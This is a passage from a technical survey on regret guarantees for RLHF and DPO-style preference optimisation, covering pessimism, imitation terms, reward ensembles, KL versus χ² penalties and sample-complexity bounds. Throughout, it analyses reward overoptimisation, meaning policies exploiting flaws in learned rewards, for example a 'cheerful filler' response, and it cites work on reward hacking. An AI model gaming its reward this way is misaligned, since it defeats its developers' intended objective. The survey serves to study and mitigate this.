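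The difficulty with FREEHAND is computational. To evaluate one policy, the algorithm has to search all the rewards that fit the data, and for neural networks this search has no closed form. Zhan and colleagues say that the problem is hard in general and suggest replacing the confidence set with a cost for poor fit:

max over π, min over r of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − b · (log-likelihood of r) },

where b > 0 sets the strength of the cost. One can then alternate between updating the reward and the policy. Each reward update lowers the score of a response sampled from the policy, raises the score of one sampled from the reference, and improves the fit to a comparison. The policy update favours responses that still score highly.

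### Pessimism as an imitation loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, a different team from Liu, Shi and Sun, proved a regret bound for a similar objective and derived a method that needs no separate reward model. They choose the policy that maximises

min over r of { η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r) },

where E_base is the average over responses from a baseline policy, L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, and η > 0 sets how much the adversary gains by lowering the policy's reward. A small η keeps the reward close to the maximum-likelihood fit.

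With rewards between 0 and R, η of order 1/√n and β = 1/√n, their Theorem 5.3 bounds the regret against any policy π by

[ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C_r(π)² + 1) · √(log(N/δ)) + 4 · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√n),

where N is now a covering number. Here J does not include the KL penalty. For a million candidates, 64,832 comparisons, C_r(π) = 1 and δ = 0.05, the part without the KL divergence is 0.27 when R = 1. When R = 3 it is 8.8, which is uninformative.

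The coverage coefficient is squared here but not in FREEHAND's bound. If a candidate reward model has root-mean-square error g on the compared reward gaps, it can underestimate π's relative value by at most C_r(π) · g, but its poorer fit adds a penalty of at least k · g²/η for some constant k. The adversary's net gain is therefore at most η · C_r(π)²/(4k), while sampling noise contributes a term of order 1/(ηn). Making η proportional to 1/(C_r(π)√n) would balance these two terms and remove the square, but C_r(π) is unknown.

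Three further steps turn this objective into an ordinary training loss.

1. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary picks the reward first and the policy then responds to it.
2. Solve for the policy. For a fixed r, the best response is the penalised optimum, π_r.
3. Write r in terms of π_r, as in DPO. The terms that depend only on the prompt cancel.

The result is

minimise over π: DPO loss + η · β · E_base[ −log π(y | x) ].

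The added term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). When the imitated responses are the preferred ones in the dataset, the term adds almost no computation because DPO already calculates their log-probabilities.

Suppose responses a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, the reference policy gives a and b equal probability, and the only comparison favours a over b. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of π(b) to π(a), so it is lowest whenever π(b) is zero and π(a) is positive. A policy that gives a and c half the time each is therefore optimal under this loss, despite a regret of 0.5. Adding the imitation term, which rewards a higher π(a), makes it optimal to give a every time.

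In the 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, following the recipes of two public Zephyr chat models. They set η to 0.005 and otherwise used the same settings for RPO and DPO. GPT-4 judged the responses to 150 test prompts for each model.

| Measure | Mistral-based: DPO | Mistral-based: RPO | Gemma-based: DPO | Gemma-based: RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
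| Win rate against the reference model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench score, from 1 to 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

In direct comparisons, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time for the Mistral-based model and 54% for the Gemma-based one. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split, although RPO did better on every measure. RPO also kept the probability of the preferred responses higher during training, which the paper interprets as less overoptimisation. But the imitation term directly rewards this probability, so the increase is weak evidence about true reward.

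### The convexity condition

Swapping the maximum and the minimum is valid only if the reward class satisfies a condition close to convexity. Roughly, for any weighted average of two rewards in the class, the class must contain a reward that serves the adversary at least as well under every policy. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but Huang and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that neural networks do not, and they prove that the guarantee can fail without it.

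To see what can go wrong, suppose that only two candidate rewards fit the data, and that labellers have compared only C and D.

| Response | First candidate | Second candidate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pessimistic policy gives C, which is worth 0.6 whichever candidate is correct. But if the adversary picks a reward first and β is small, the resulting policy is nearly optimal for that reward, so it gives A or B. If the other candidate is the true reward, this policy is worth about 0, which is about 0.6 less than C, a response the data cover well. If the class were convex, it would also contain the average of the two candidates, for which C is the best response.

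The formal counterexample also has just two candidate rewards. For any n ≥ 2, Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy has a density ratio of at most 2 everywhere. With at least a constant probability, the DPO-plus-SFT policy falls short of that policy by

- at least a constant if β ≤ 1/(2 log n)
- at least a constant divided by log n if β ≥ 1/(2 log n).

No choice of η avoids this. When regret falls only as 1/log n, halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. The original max–min objective can succeed on the same problem, so the swap causes the failure, not pessimism itself.

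The December 2024 version of the paper by Liu and colleagues states the condition explicitly and gives the class of Lipschitz functions, whose rate of change is limited, as a further example that satisfies it. This is a partial defence, because a sufficiently large network can approximate such a convex class. But the networks that a fixed architecture can represent do not form a convex class, and the paper's discussion does not address this gap. The counterexample uses a class of two rewards and imitates responses from π_ref, whereas the experiments used large networks and imitated preferred responses. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee for DPO plus SFT, but it does not show that the method works badly in practice.

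### Uncertainty penalties and ensembles

A more direct approach keeps a separate reward model and subtracts an estimate of its uncertainty from each score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives such a penalty from the same worst-case argument as pessimistic maximum likelihood, but replaces S with Σ, the feature covariance of responses from the supervised model. For a response with features h, the adjusted reward is

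r̂ − f · √((h − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − v)).

The paper uses this result to explain why its own regulariser, IBL, reduces overoptimisation.

This penalty applies to each response separately, while the one in pessimistic maximum likelihood applies to the policy's average features. The average of the separate norms is never smaller than the norm of the average, so the per-response version is at least as cautious. If a policy makes summaries more formal on half the prompts and equally less formal on the other half, the average features do not change and an error in the weight on formality cancels out, but the per-response version still penalises both changes.

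Ensembles of reward models do not need a covariance matrix. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three existing rules for combining the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It argues for replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards, and derives one effective reward from that distribution.

One of its two derivations is a softened worst case. An adversary may change the distribution of rewards, p, but has to pay τ times the KL divergence between the new distribution and p. By a standard result, the effective reward is then

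−τ · log E_p[ exp(−r/τ) ].

It approaches the mean as τ grows and the minimum as τ falls to zero. If p is normal, it equals the mean minus 1/(2τ) times the variance, so the third ensemble rule is the special case where the uncertainty is normally distributed.

Suppose four reward models score a good summary at 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, and score the string of cheerful filler at 8, 5, 3 and 0.

| Rule | Good summary | Filler |
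|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| Softened worst case, τ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

Every rule except the mean favours the good summary, but this result depends on the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1, the filler's softened worst case would be 1.33, and the filler would be chosen instead.

All of these rules fail if the four models make the same mistake. If they scored the filler at 4.2, 4.1, 3.9 and 3.8, the disagreement would be small and every rule in the table would choose the filler. Models trained on the same comparisons from the same pretrained network are likely to share some errors. The theoretical guarantees avoid this problem because they are based on every reward that fits the data, including those that give the filler its true reward of −3. Four fitted models are only a small sample from that set, and their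 lowest original score for the filler was 0.

More comparisons shrink the confidence set, but this helps only if the set is centred on the right reward. If labellers share a bias, such as the earlier bonus for confident-sounding summaries, the set narrows around the biased reward and eventually excludes r*. The penalty on confident summaries shrinks along with the set, although the reward model still overrates them.

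## Penalties for leaving the reference policy

Finding the worst case over every reward that fits the data is impractical for a large language model, so developers usually rely on the KL penalty, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as typical. The reward model scores a response once, at the end, while the training algorithm spreads the penalty over the tokens. The penalty for each token is about β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under π_ref.

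A penalty keeps the trained policy where the data cover it better, but also biases it towards π_ref. In the example with responses A, B and C, the policy that maximises r̂ always gives the overrated response C and has a regret of 0.40. With a KL penalty and β = 0.1, the policy gives C only 4% of the time and its regret is 0.07. But if r̂ had been exactly right, the unpenalised policy would have had no regret, while the penalised one would still have had a regret of 0.03.

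This bias can be large in practice. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training on rewards from an automatic checker, and in one of its settings, raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty because such models have to move far from where they started. It can do this partly because a fixed rule checks its answers, so there is no learned reward to exploit.

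From here until the last part of this section, the compared responses come from the reference policy, so μ = π_ref.

### Coverage inside a KL ball

Song and colleagues show how a KL penalty limits the policies that a regret bound has to consider. Suppose all learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the penalised optimum π̂ must do at least as well as π_ref does without one:

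E_π̂[r̂] − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂].

The two expected rewards differ by at most 2R′, and therefore

KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy stays within a divergence of 20 from π_ref. Let K be the largest density ratio that any policy in this ball around π_ref gives to any response. Theorem 4.2 bounds the regret, measured in the objective J with the penalty included, by a constant times K · ε. The bound requires more than single-policy coverage but less than all-policy coverage, because the data need not cover policies outside the ball.

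The factor K is larger than necessary. The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz once to pairs of responses, one from each policy, so the two density ratios multiply. Applying it to each policy separately gives 2√K · ε. For K = 100, the bound is then 20ε instead of about 141ε.

The argument works only if rewards are bounded. If a reward model could give a response an unlimited score, no fixed β would keep the policy in any ball. Song and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

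### Why DPO can leave the ball

DPO starts from the same penalised objective, but its loss depends on the policy's probabilities only for responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues show how this can go wrong in an example with three responses. The reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to each of y₁ and y₂ and zero to y₃, so the penalised optimum also assigns zero to y₃.

If a policy multiplies the optimal probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by e^(−s/β), its implicit DPO reward is wrong by s on both responses. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the factor is 0.82, leaving 18% of the probability for y₃. An error of 0.01 would count as an excellent fit to the data, and it doesn't change the DPO loss at all, because it is the same for both responses and cancels in the comparison.

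The divergence from π_ref is then infinite, so the penalised value is −∞ (Proposition 4.1). The loss in expected reward, without the penalty in J, is finite. If y₃ were the string of cheerful filler, with a true reward of −3, and the other responses had a true reward of 1, the policy would lose 0.73 in expected reward.

A policy trained on a separate reward model avoids this failure. Its training algorithm estimates the penalty from the policy's own responses, so if the policy gave y₃ even occasionally, the penalty would outweigh any finite reward.

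Song and colleagues also prove that DPO's regret is bounded when π_ref covers every policy, where K is now the largest density ratio between any policy and π_ref. This guarantee is vacuous for a language model because K is too large. More than 10^200 summaries are possible, so some have a probability below 10^(−200) under π_ref, and K exceeds 10^200.

The counterexample shows that a bad policy can fit the data well, but training may not produce such a policy. It is less likely to do so when responses share features. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, Song and colleagues compared only 50 of the responses, but DPO still raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. In another simulation, they compared half of 500 unrelated responses, and DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about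 their quality.

### HyPO

To keep DPO's policy close to the reference policy, Song and colleagues proposed hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty estimated on fresh responses from the current policy, which need no labels. In 2024 they tested HyPO on the Reddit summarisation data, with two small Pythia models and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
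|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

The win rates had standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points over three runs, so the gain is clearer for the larger model. HyPO remained below PPO, which suggests that the penalty explains only part of the difference between the methods.

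In another experiment, on general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% before preference training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. HyPO had an extra penalty on long responses in this experiment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL term. Sampling new responses raised the training time from 3 hours to 18.

### How far a KL penalty lets a policy go

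A policy with a divergence of 49 is still far from the reference policy and could answer every prompt with a response that π_ref produces with probability 5 × 10⁻²². *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise argues that when a model exploits a faulty checker, a KL bound keeps bad outputs rare only if the bound is small and the reference policy seldom produces them. If 1% of the reference policy's outputs are bad, a policy with a divergence of 1 can produce them about 36% of the time.

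KL averages only the logarithm of the density ratio, so responses that are rare under the reference policy add little to it. The earlier policy gives a one-in-a-billion response 1% of the time, yet its KL penalty with β = 0.05 is less than 0.01. If r̂ overrates that response by 1, the policy's estimated reward rises by 0.01, which is more than the penalty.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the penalised reward can have a density ratio to the reference policy as large as e^10, or about 22,000. Song and colleagues recognised this weakness and conjectured that covering π* alone is not enough for a KL-penalised policy.

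### Deriving a penalty from the error bound

Huang and colleagues replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is C(π) apart from constants. The choice follows from the inequality that carries reward error from the data to a policy,

error under π ≤ √C(π) · ε.

For any β > 0, the product on the right is at most

(β/2) · C(π) + ε²/(2β),

because the difference between the two expressions is a perfect square. If we subtract (β/2) · C(π) from a policy's learned reward, what remains can exceed its true reward by at most ε²/(2β). That limit is the same for every policy, however badly the data cover it.

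Let π̂ maximise Ĵ(π) − (β/2) · C(π). Its regret splits into three parts, as before:

- The error at π*, together with the penalty that π* pays, is at most √C(π*) · ε + (β/2) · C(π*).
- The gap between the penalised learned rewards of π* and π̂ is at most zero, because π̂ has the highest.
- The error at π̂, less the penalty that π̂ pays, is at most ε²/(2β).

Adding them gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C(π*) · ε + (β/2) · C(π*) + ε²/(2β).

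The regret bound no longer depends on the coverage of π̂, so the penalty is a form of pessimism. Unlike a confidence set, it can be computed from the density ratio of each response alone. The same argument fails for a KL penalty, because no fixed multiple of KL(π ‖ π_ref) offsets an error that grows with √C(π).

Under this penalty, the density ratio of a response is linear in its learned reward:

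π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) = max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ(x))/β),

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With rewards between 0 and R, the ratio never exceeds 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1 the limit is 11, compared with 22,000 under KL. The table shows the effect on A, B and C.

| β | C's share under KL | Regret | C's share under χ² | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4% | 0.07 | 2% | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.11 | 4% | 0.06 |
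| 0.02 | 95% | 0.38 | 8% | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.40 | 16% | 0.11 |

The same β does not mean the same strength, though. Since r̂ scores A and B equally, each penalty only determines how often the policy gives C, and a larger β under KL would reproduce any entry in the χ² columns. What the table shows is that a KL penalty is far more sensitive to β. (Neither penalty beats staying at the data distribution here, because r̂ has nothing correct to teach about these responses.)

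### When no β works for KL

With several prompts, the choice of divergence can matter even if β is ideal. Huang and colleagues prove this with two equally likely prompts, and we can work through their construction for 10,000 comparisons.

On each prompt, the reference policy gives one common response half the time. On prompt 1, this response is worth 0.038, every other response is worth 0, and r̂ is correct. On prompt 2, the common response is worth 0.5, and two rare responses each have a probability of 1 in 20,000. One rare response is worth 1. The other is worth 0, as are all remaining responses.

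The chance that no comparison on prompt 2 includes a rare response is about 37%. In that case, the data contain no information about which of the two rare responses is good, and r̂ may rank them in the wrong order. Always giving the common response is a safe alternative that the data cover well, with a density ratio of 2.

A KL penalty needs a large β to make the overrated response rare on prompt 2, but a small β to let the policy act on the common response's slight but well-established advantage on prompt 1. With β = 0.054, the policy gives the overrated response half the time on prompt 2, and its regret against the safe policy is 0.13. The best β, about 0.11, gives a regret of 0.013, mostly because the policy gives the common response only 59% of the time on prompt 1. With a χ² penalty and β = 0.01, the regret is 0.0007. The policy then always gives the common response on prompt 1, and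 gives the overrated one on prompt 2 only 0.3% of the time.

This confirms the conjecture of Song and colleagues, at least if ties between equally likely rewards can be broken unfavorably. The gap is a worst-case result. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also finds KL strictly worse than χ² in that case, but notes that the two differ little when the policy class excludes policies far from π_ref.

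### χPO

Huang and colleagues also wanted a method as simple as DPO, which requires writing the reward in terms of the policy. The χ² penalty alone does not allow this, because it can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and the reward of such a response could then be anything below λ(x). They therefore add a KL penalty, which keeps every probability positive. With w for the density ratio π/π_ref, the reward becomes

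r(x, y) = β · φ(w) + a term that depends only on the prompt, where φ(w) = w + log w.

DPO has φ(w) = log w. The new method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), chooses the policy that maximises

Σᵢ log σ( clip[ β · φ(wᵢ⁺) − β · φ(wᵢ⁻) ] ),

where wᵢ⁺ and wᵢ⁻ are the density ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and the clip limits the difference to between −2R and 2R.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the data imply that one response's reward is 1 higher than another's. If the worse response stays at its reference probability, DPO makes the better one 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, while χPO makes it 8.8 times as likely. When w, the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability, is small, the logarithm dominates, so both methods reduce the probability of bad responses at a similar exponential rate. The weight on the KL term can be reduced to any positive value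 without changing the guarantee.

Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every π* at once,

With a penalty of strength β for leaving the reference policy, the regret of the learned policy π̂ relative to π* satisfies J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c · [ √C(π*) · ε + β · C(π*) + ε²/β ] with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε = V · e^(2R) · √(log(N/δ)/n) is the estimation error from n human comparisons, and C(π*) is larger when the data cover π* less well. A stronger penalty increases the term β · C(π*) but reduces ε²/β.

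Here ε is an upper bound on the statistical error, N is the number of candidate policies, and V bounds the differences in reward that these policies can imply. Up to constants, the three terms are those derived above: the statistical error at π*, the bias from the penalty, and the remaining overoptimisation. The theorem assumes that one candidate is the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. It does not require the convexity condition that limits DPO with an imitation term.

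The exponential factor makes the bound loose when the reward range is wide. With a million candidates, 64,832 comparisons and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.24 if R = 1 and V = 2, but 39 if R = 3 and V = 6. The guarantee also depends only on density ratios, so shared features do not tighten it, although they do tighten the feature-space norm. Huang and colleagues say that their techniques do not appear to be able to give a tighter coefficient.

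The Bradley–Terry assumption matters here too. Under general preferences, A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so policies are compared by how well they do against their strongest opponent. Data that covers one good policy is then provably not enough. In one problem with only two possible preference models, every method can fail by at least a constant amount, however many comparisons it has.

One can also apply the χ² penalty to an ordinary reward model and train with PPO. The penalty is difficult to estimate from samples because π/π_ref can be very large for a few responses. Huang and colleagues therefore use a smoothed penalty that replaces this ratio with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which never exceeds 1/η. This version removes V from the bound but adds terms for inexact optimisation and for the finite number of unlabelled prompts.

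### Choosing β

Minimising the derived bound over β gives

β = ε/√C(π*),

and the regret is then at most 2√C(π*) · ε. Suppose ε = 0.02 and C(π*) = 25. The best β is 0.004 and the bound is 0.20. With a β ten times too large or ten times too small, the bound is 0.61.

Since ε falls as 1/√n, β should fall at the same rate. With β = 0.02, the bound in this example is 0.36. If a developer bought four times as many comparisons but kept β the same, the bound would fall only to 0.30, because most of it is bias. If the developer also halved β, the bound would fall to 0.18.

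The best β depends on π*, which the data do not identify. A policy that is much better than π_ref but poorly covered calls for a smaller β than one that is modestly better and close to π_ref, and deciding between them requires knowing their true rewards. Huang and colleagues say this makes it unclear how to select β from data. Setting β in proportion to ε does not require knowing π*, but the regret bound then grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.

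Loss on held-out comparisons is also a poor guide to a policy's win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a worse win rate than other checkpoints. A developer can train policies with several values of β and ask people to compare their responses, but that requires buying new labels.

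Another approach sets the penalty by the quality of the reward model. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies a learned or hand-written reward whose correlation with the true reward is ρ under the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises the resulting strength of the χ² penalty as σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward. This is 0.44σ when ρ = 0.9 and 0.14σ when ρ = 0.99. It plays the role of ε and does not depend on π*, but the developer still has to estimate ρ, which depends on the true reward.

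### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation data, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. For 512 prompts, GPT-4o compared the generated summaries with those in the fine-tuning data. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
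| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO differ by 0.7 points at their best settings, well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. The advantage of χPO is that it still works when β is too small or training goes on too long. This is useful because β is hard to choose, and it agrees with the theory. But χPO also stayed closer to π_ref than DPO at the same β, so part of the advantage may reflect a stronger penalty.

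Most of the runs did not use the χ² penalty itself. The density ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues ran a small grid search over variants of φ, for which DPO has no equivalent. In five of the six settings they used w^(1/4) in place of w. This variant corresponds to a divergence between KL and χ², and they expect its guarantee to tighten more slowly as n grows. At β = 0.005, a reward advantage of 1 over a response that stays at its reference probability allows a density ratio of about 200 with the original φ, 1.5 billion with the variant, and e^200 with DPO. The experiment is therefore better evidence for penalties stronger than KL than for χ² in particular.

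*Correlated Proxies* tested the χ² penalty outside language models, in simulated environments known for reward hacking, where policies exploit flaws in the reward. The penalty applied to changes in how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Results tended to depend less on the penalty's strength with χ² than with KL, and policies trained with χ² often reached a higher true reward. For language models, *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to labels that are corrupted or altered to protect privacy.

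Other recent work compares the KL penalty with alternatives. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with one trained to be pessimistic, as one would expect if both protect against the same errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tuned several methods separately for each model size. Training without a penalty usually improved only modestly on the starting model. A KL penalty worked fairly well, though resetting the reference policy during training was sometimes better. The paper's own method could replace the KL penalty. It penalises the gradient of the reward to favour policies whose reward changes little when their parameters do.

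### When the data come from somewhere else

The derivation of the χ² penalty assumed μ = π_ref. If they differ, the penalty measures distance from π_ref when it should measure distance from μ. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* demonstrates this in an example with three responses.

| Response | Average true reward | Probability in the data | Probability under π_ref |
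|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.00025 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.9995 |

Response 2 is the best, and the data cover it very well, but a policy that always gives it has a density ratio of 4,000 relative to π_ref. With β = 0.001, the value in the experiment, the penalty (β/2) · C(π) would be 2, which exceeds the 0.5 gain in reward. Even with a perfect reward model, the penalised policy would give response 2 only about 12% of the time. More comparisons would not change this unless the developer also reduced β.

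This mismatch is common because developers often train on public datasets of other models' responses. The same paper tested χPO on one such dataset, UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. It compared χPO with PEPO, the paper's own method, and with DPO plus an imitation term, and reported each method's best-epoch win rate against the starting model.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation term |
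|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χPO still improved on the starting models by a wide margin although its guarantee did not apply, and on Mistral it clearly beat the imitation term. PEPO did better on both, in a test that its own developers ran.

PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then gives each response a probability roughly proportional to the lowest that any of these policies assigns, so a response needs support from all of them. Its regret bound grows with √C(π*), where C(π*) is measured against the true data distribution. The developer doesn't need to know that distribution or C(π*). However, the theorem treats every response as unrelated to the others, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number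 of possible responses. Language models have far too many possible responses for the bound to be informative.

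## Why a KL-penalised objective can need fewer comparisons

Most of the regret bounds so far fall as 1/√n, so halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons. Several papers since 2024 prove a faster rate of 1/n, under which twice as many are enough. They get it by changing what regret measures. Let

J_β(π) = E[ r*(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and let π_β be the policy that maximises it, which is the reference policy tilted towards high true reward. The penalised regret of π̂ is J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂). If t is the regret a developer is aiming for (the papers call it ε, which here already means statistical error), the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/t on this yardstick and as 1/t² on the usual one.

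### Why the error enters squared

Take one prompt with two responses that π_ref gives equally often. The true reward of A exceeds that of B by g, and the reward model puts the gap at ĝ. The penalised optimum gives A with probability σ(g/β), and the trained policy gives it with probability σ(ĝ/β). Substituting the closed form of π_β into J_β shows that, for any number of responses,

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_β).

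The KL divergence between two nearby policies is quadratic in the difference between them. With two responses and p = σ(g/β), this gives

penalised regret ≈ p(1 − p) · (ĝ − g)²/(2β),

and the penalised regret never exceeds (ĝ − g)²/(8β).

The table checks this for g = 1 and β = 1, with a reward model that underestimates the gap.

| Error in the gap | Fall in true reward | Fall in penalty | Penalised regret |
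|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.0175 |
| 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.0042 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.0010 |

Halving the reward-model error halves the loss of true reward but divides the penalised regret by about four. A policy that stays slightly too close to the reference policy receives less reward but also incurs a smaller KL penalty. Near π_β these two effects almost cancel, because J_β is flat at its maximum.

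Earlier analyses of the penalised objective did not show this because they bounded the reward errors at π_β and π̂ separately. Suppose the whole error of 0.2 in the second row comes from underrating A. The reward error is then 0.146 at π_β and 0.138 at π̂. Adding the two gives a bound of 0.284, but the actual regret is 0.0042 because the two errors have opposite effects on it.

With n comparisons of two closely matched responses, the squared error of the estimated reward gap averages about 4/n, so the expected penalised regret is at most about 1/(2βn). A policy that picks the response with the higher learned reward does worst when the true gap is about 1.5/√n, which is hard to detect but large enough for a mistake to matter. Its expected regret in true reward is then about 0.34/√n. The table gives the numbers of comparisons that follow from these formulas.

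| Target regret | True reward, no penalty | Penalised, β = 1 | Penalised, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,200 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 120,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 12 million | 5,000 | 100,000 |

At β = 0.05, little of the advantage remains for a target of 0.01. The fast rate, 1/(βt), is smaller than 1/t² only when the target t is below the penalty's strength β.

Real reward models may be far from that regime. The one considered earlier, with 2,000 features and 64,832 comparisons, had an estimated error of 0.47 in its reward gaps. With β = 0.05, the quadratic bound for an error of that size is 0.55, which is looser than bounding the regret by the error itself. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 88 times as many comparisons, or 5.7 million.

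### Two rounds of labelling

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, extended the quadratic argument to any number of responses. Their Lemma 3.9 implies that

penalised regret ≤ (1/β) · E_mid[ e² ],

where e is the reward error and the average is over a policy π_mid, the penalised optimum for some reward between r* and r̂. Nobody knows which one, so the data have to cover every candidate for π_mid.

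They handle this with two rounds of labelling.

1. Collect n₁ comparisons of responses from π_ref, fit a reward model, and compute its penalised optimum π̂₀.
2. Collect n₂ comparisons of responses from π̂₀, refit the reward model on both sets, and output the new penalised optimum.

Theorem 4.7 guarantees a penalised regret of order t with

n₁ of order e^B · (D²/β²) · log(N/δ) and n₂ of order e^B · (1/(βt)) · log(N/δ),

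where rewards lie between 0 and B and N is a covering number of the reward class, which must contain r*. The coefficient D² is a form of all-policy coverage. It is the smallest number such that, for any two rewards in the class, their squared difference on any single response is at most D² times the variance of that difference under π_ref, after allowing for a shift at each prompt. For linear rewards, D² is at most the largest squared feature-space norm of any response, and a well-chosen reference policy can bring it down to order d. If responses share no features, D² is of the order of one over the probability of the rarest response.

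The first round only has to make the reward model accurate to within about β on every response. The density ratio between π_mid and π̂₀ is then at most a constant (e⁴, or about 55, in the version of the proof for numerical scores). Responses from π̂₀ therefore cover π_mid however large D² is, and the second round can be used to make the reward model more precise.

Coverage therefore adds a separate term to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying the 1/t term. (The bound from cutting off rare responses is also additive, but it sums errors, not comparisons.) The figures below omit the factor e^B · log(N/δ), which they all share. With β = 0.1 and D² = 1,000, a target of t = 0.001 needs 100,000 comparisons in the first round and 10,000 in the second. With a single round in which every response came from π_ref, the same argument would require D²/(βt), or 10 million. Halving the target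 adds 10,000 comparisons to the two-round total but doubles the one-round figure.

The theorem holds for any positive t, but the 1/t term dominates the total only when t is below β/D², which is 0.0001 in this example. The matching lower bound is that, for t below 1/256 and β below 1/4, every method needs at least on the order of log N times the smaller of 1/(βt) and 1/t² comparisons on some problem. Both results also hold when labellers give numerical scores, with B² in place of e^B in the upper bound.

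The additive form depends on how one measures coverage. Under the density-ratio condition of Song and colleagues, which covers only policies in a KL ball around π_ref, the number of comparisons is again the product of the largest ratio in the ball and 1/(βt). Zhao and colleagues leave open whether this can be improved. In a small simulation with five responses per prompt, splitting the comparisons equally between the two rounds gave much lower regret than drawing all of them from π_ref.

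### Learning from a fixed dataset

Without a second round, pessimism can replace all-policy coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) apply pessimism in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* by subtracting an uncertainty allowance from the learned reward of each response, then computing the penalised optimum as usual. Their main theorems cover learning from scores, and an appendix extends them to comparisons.

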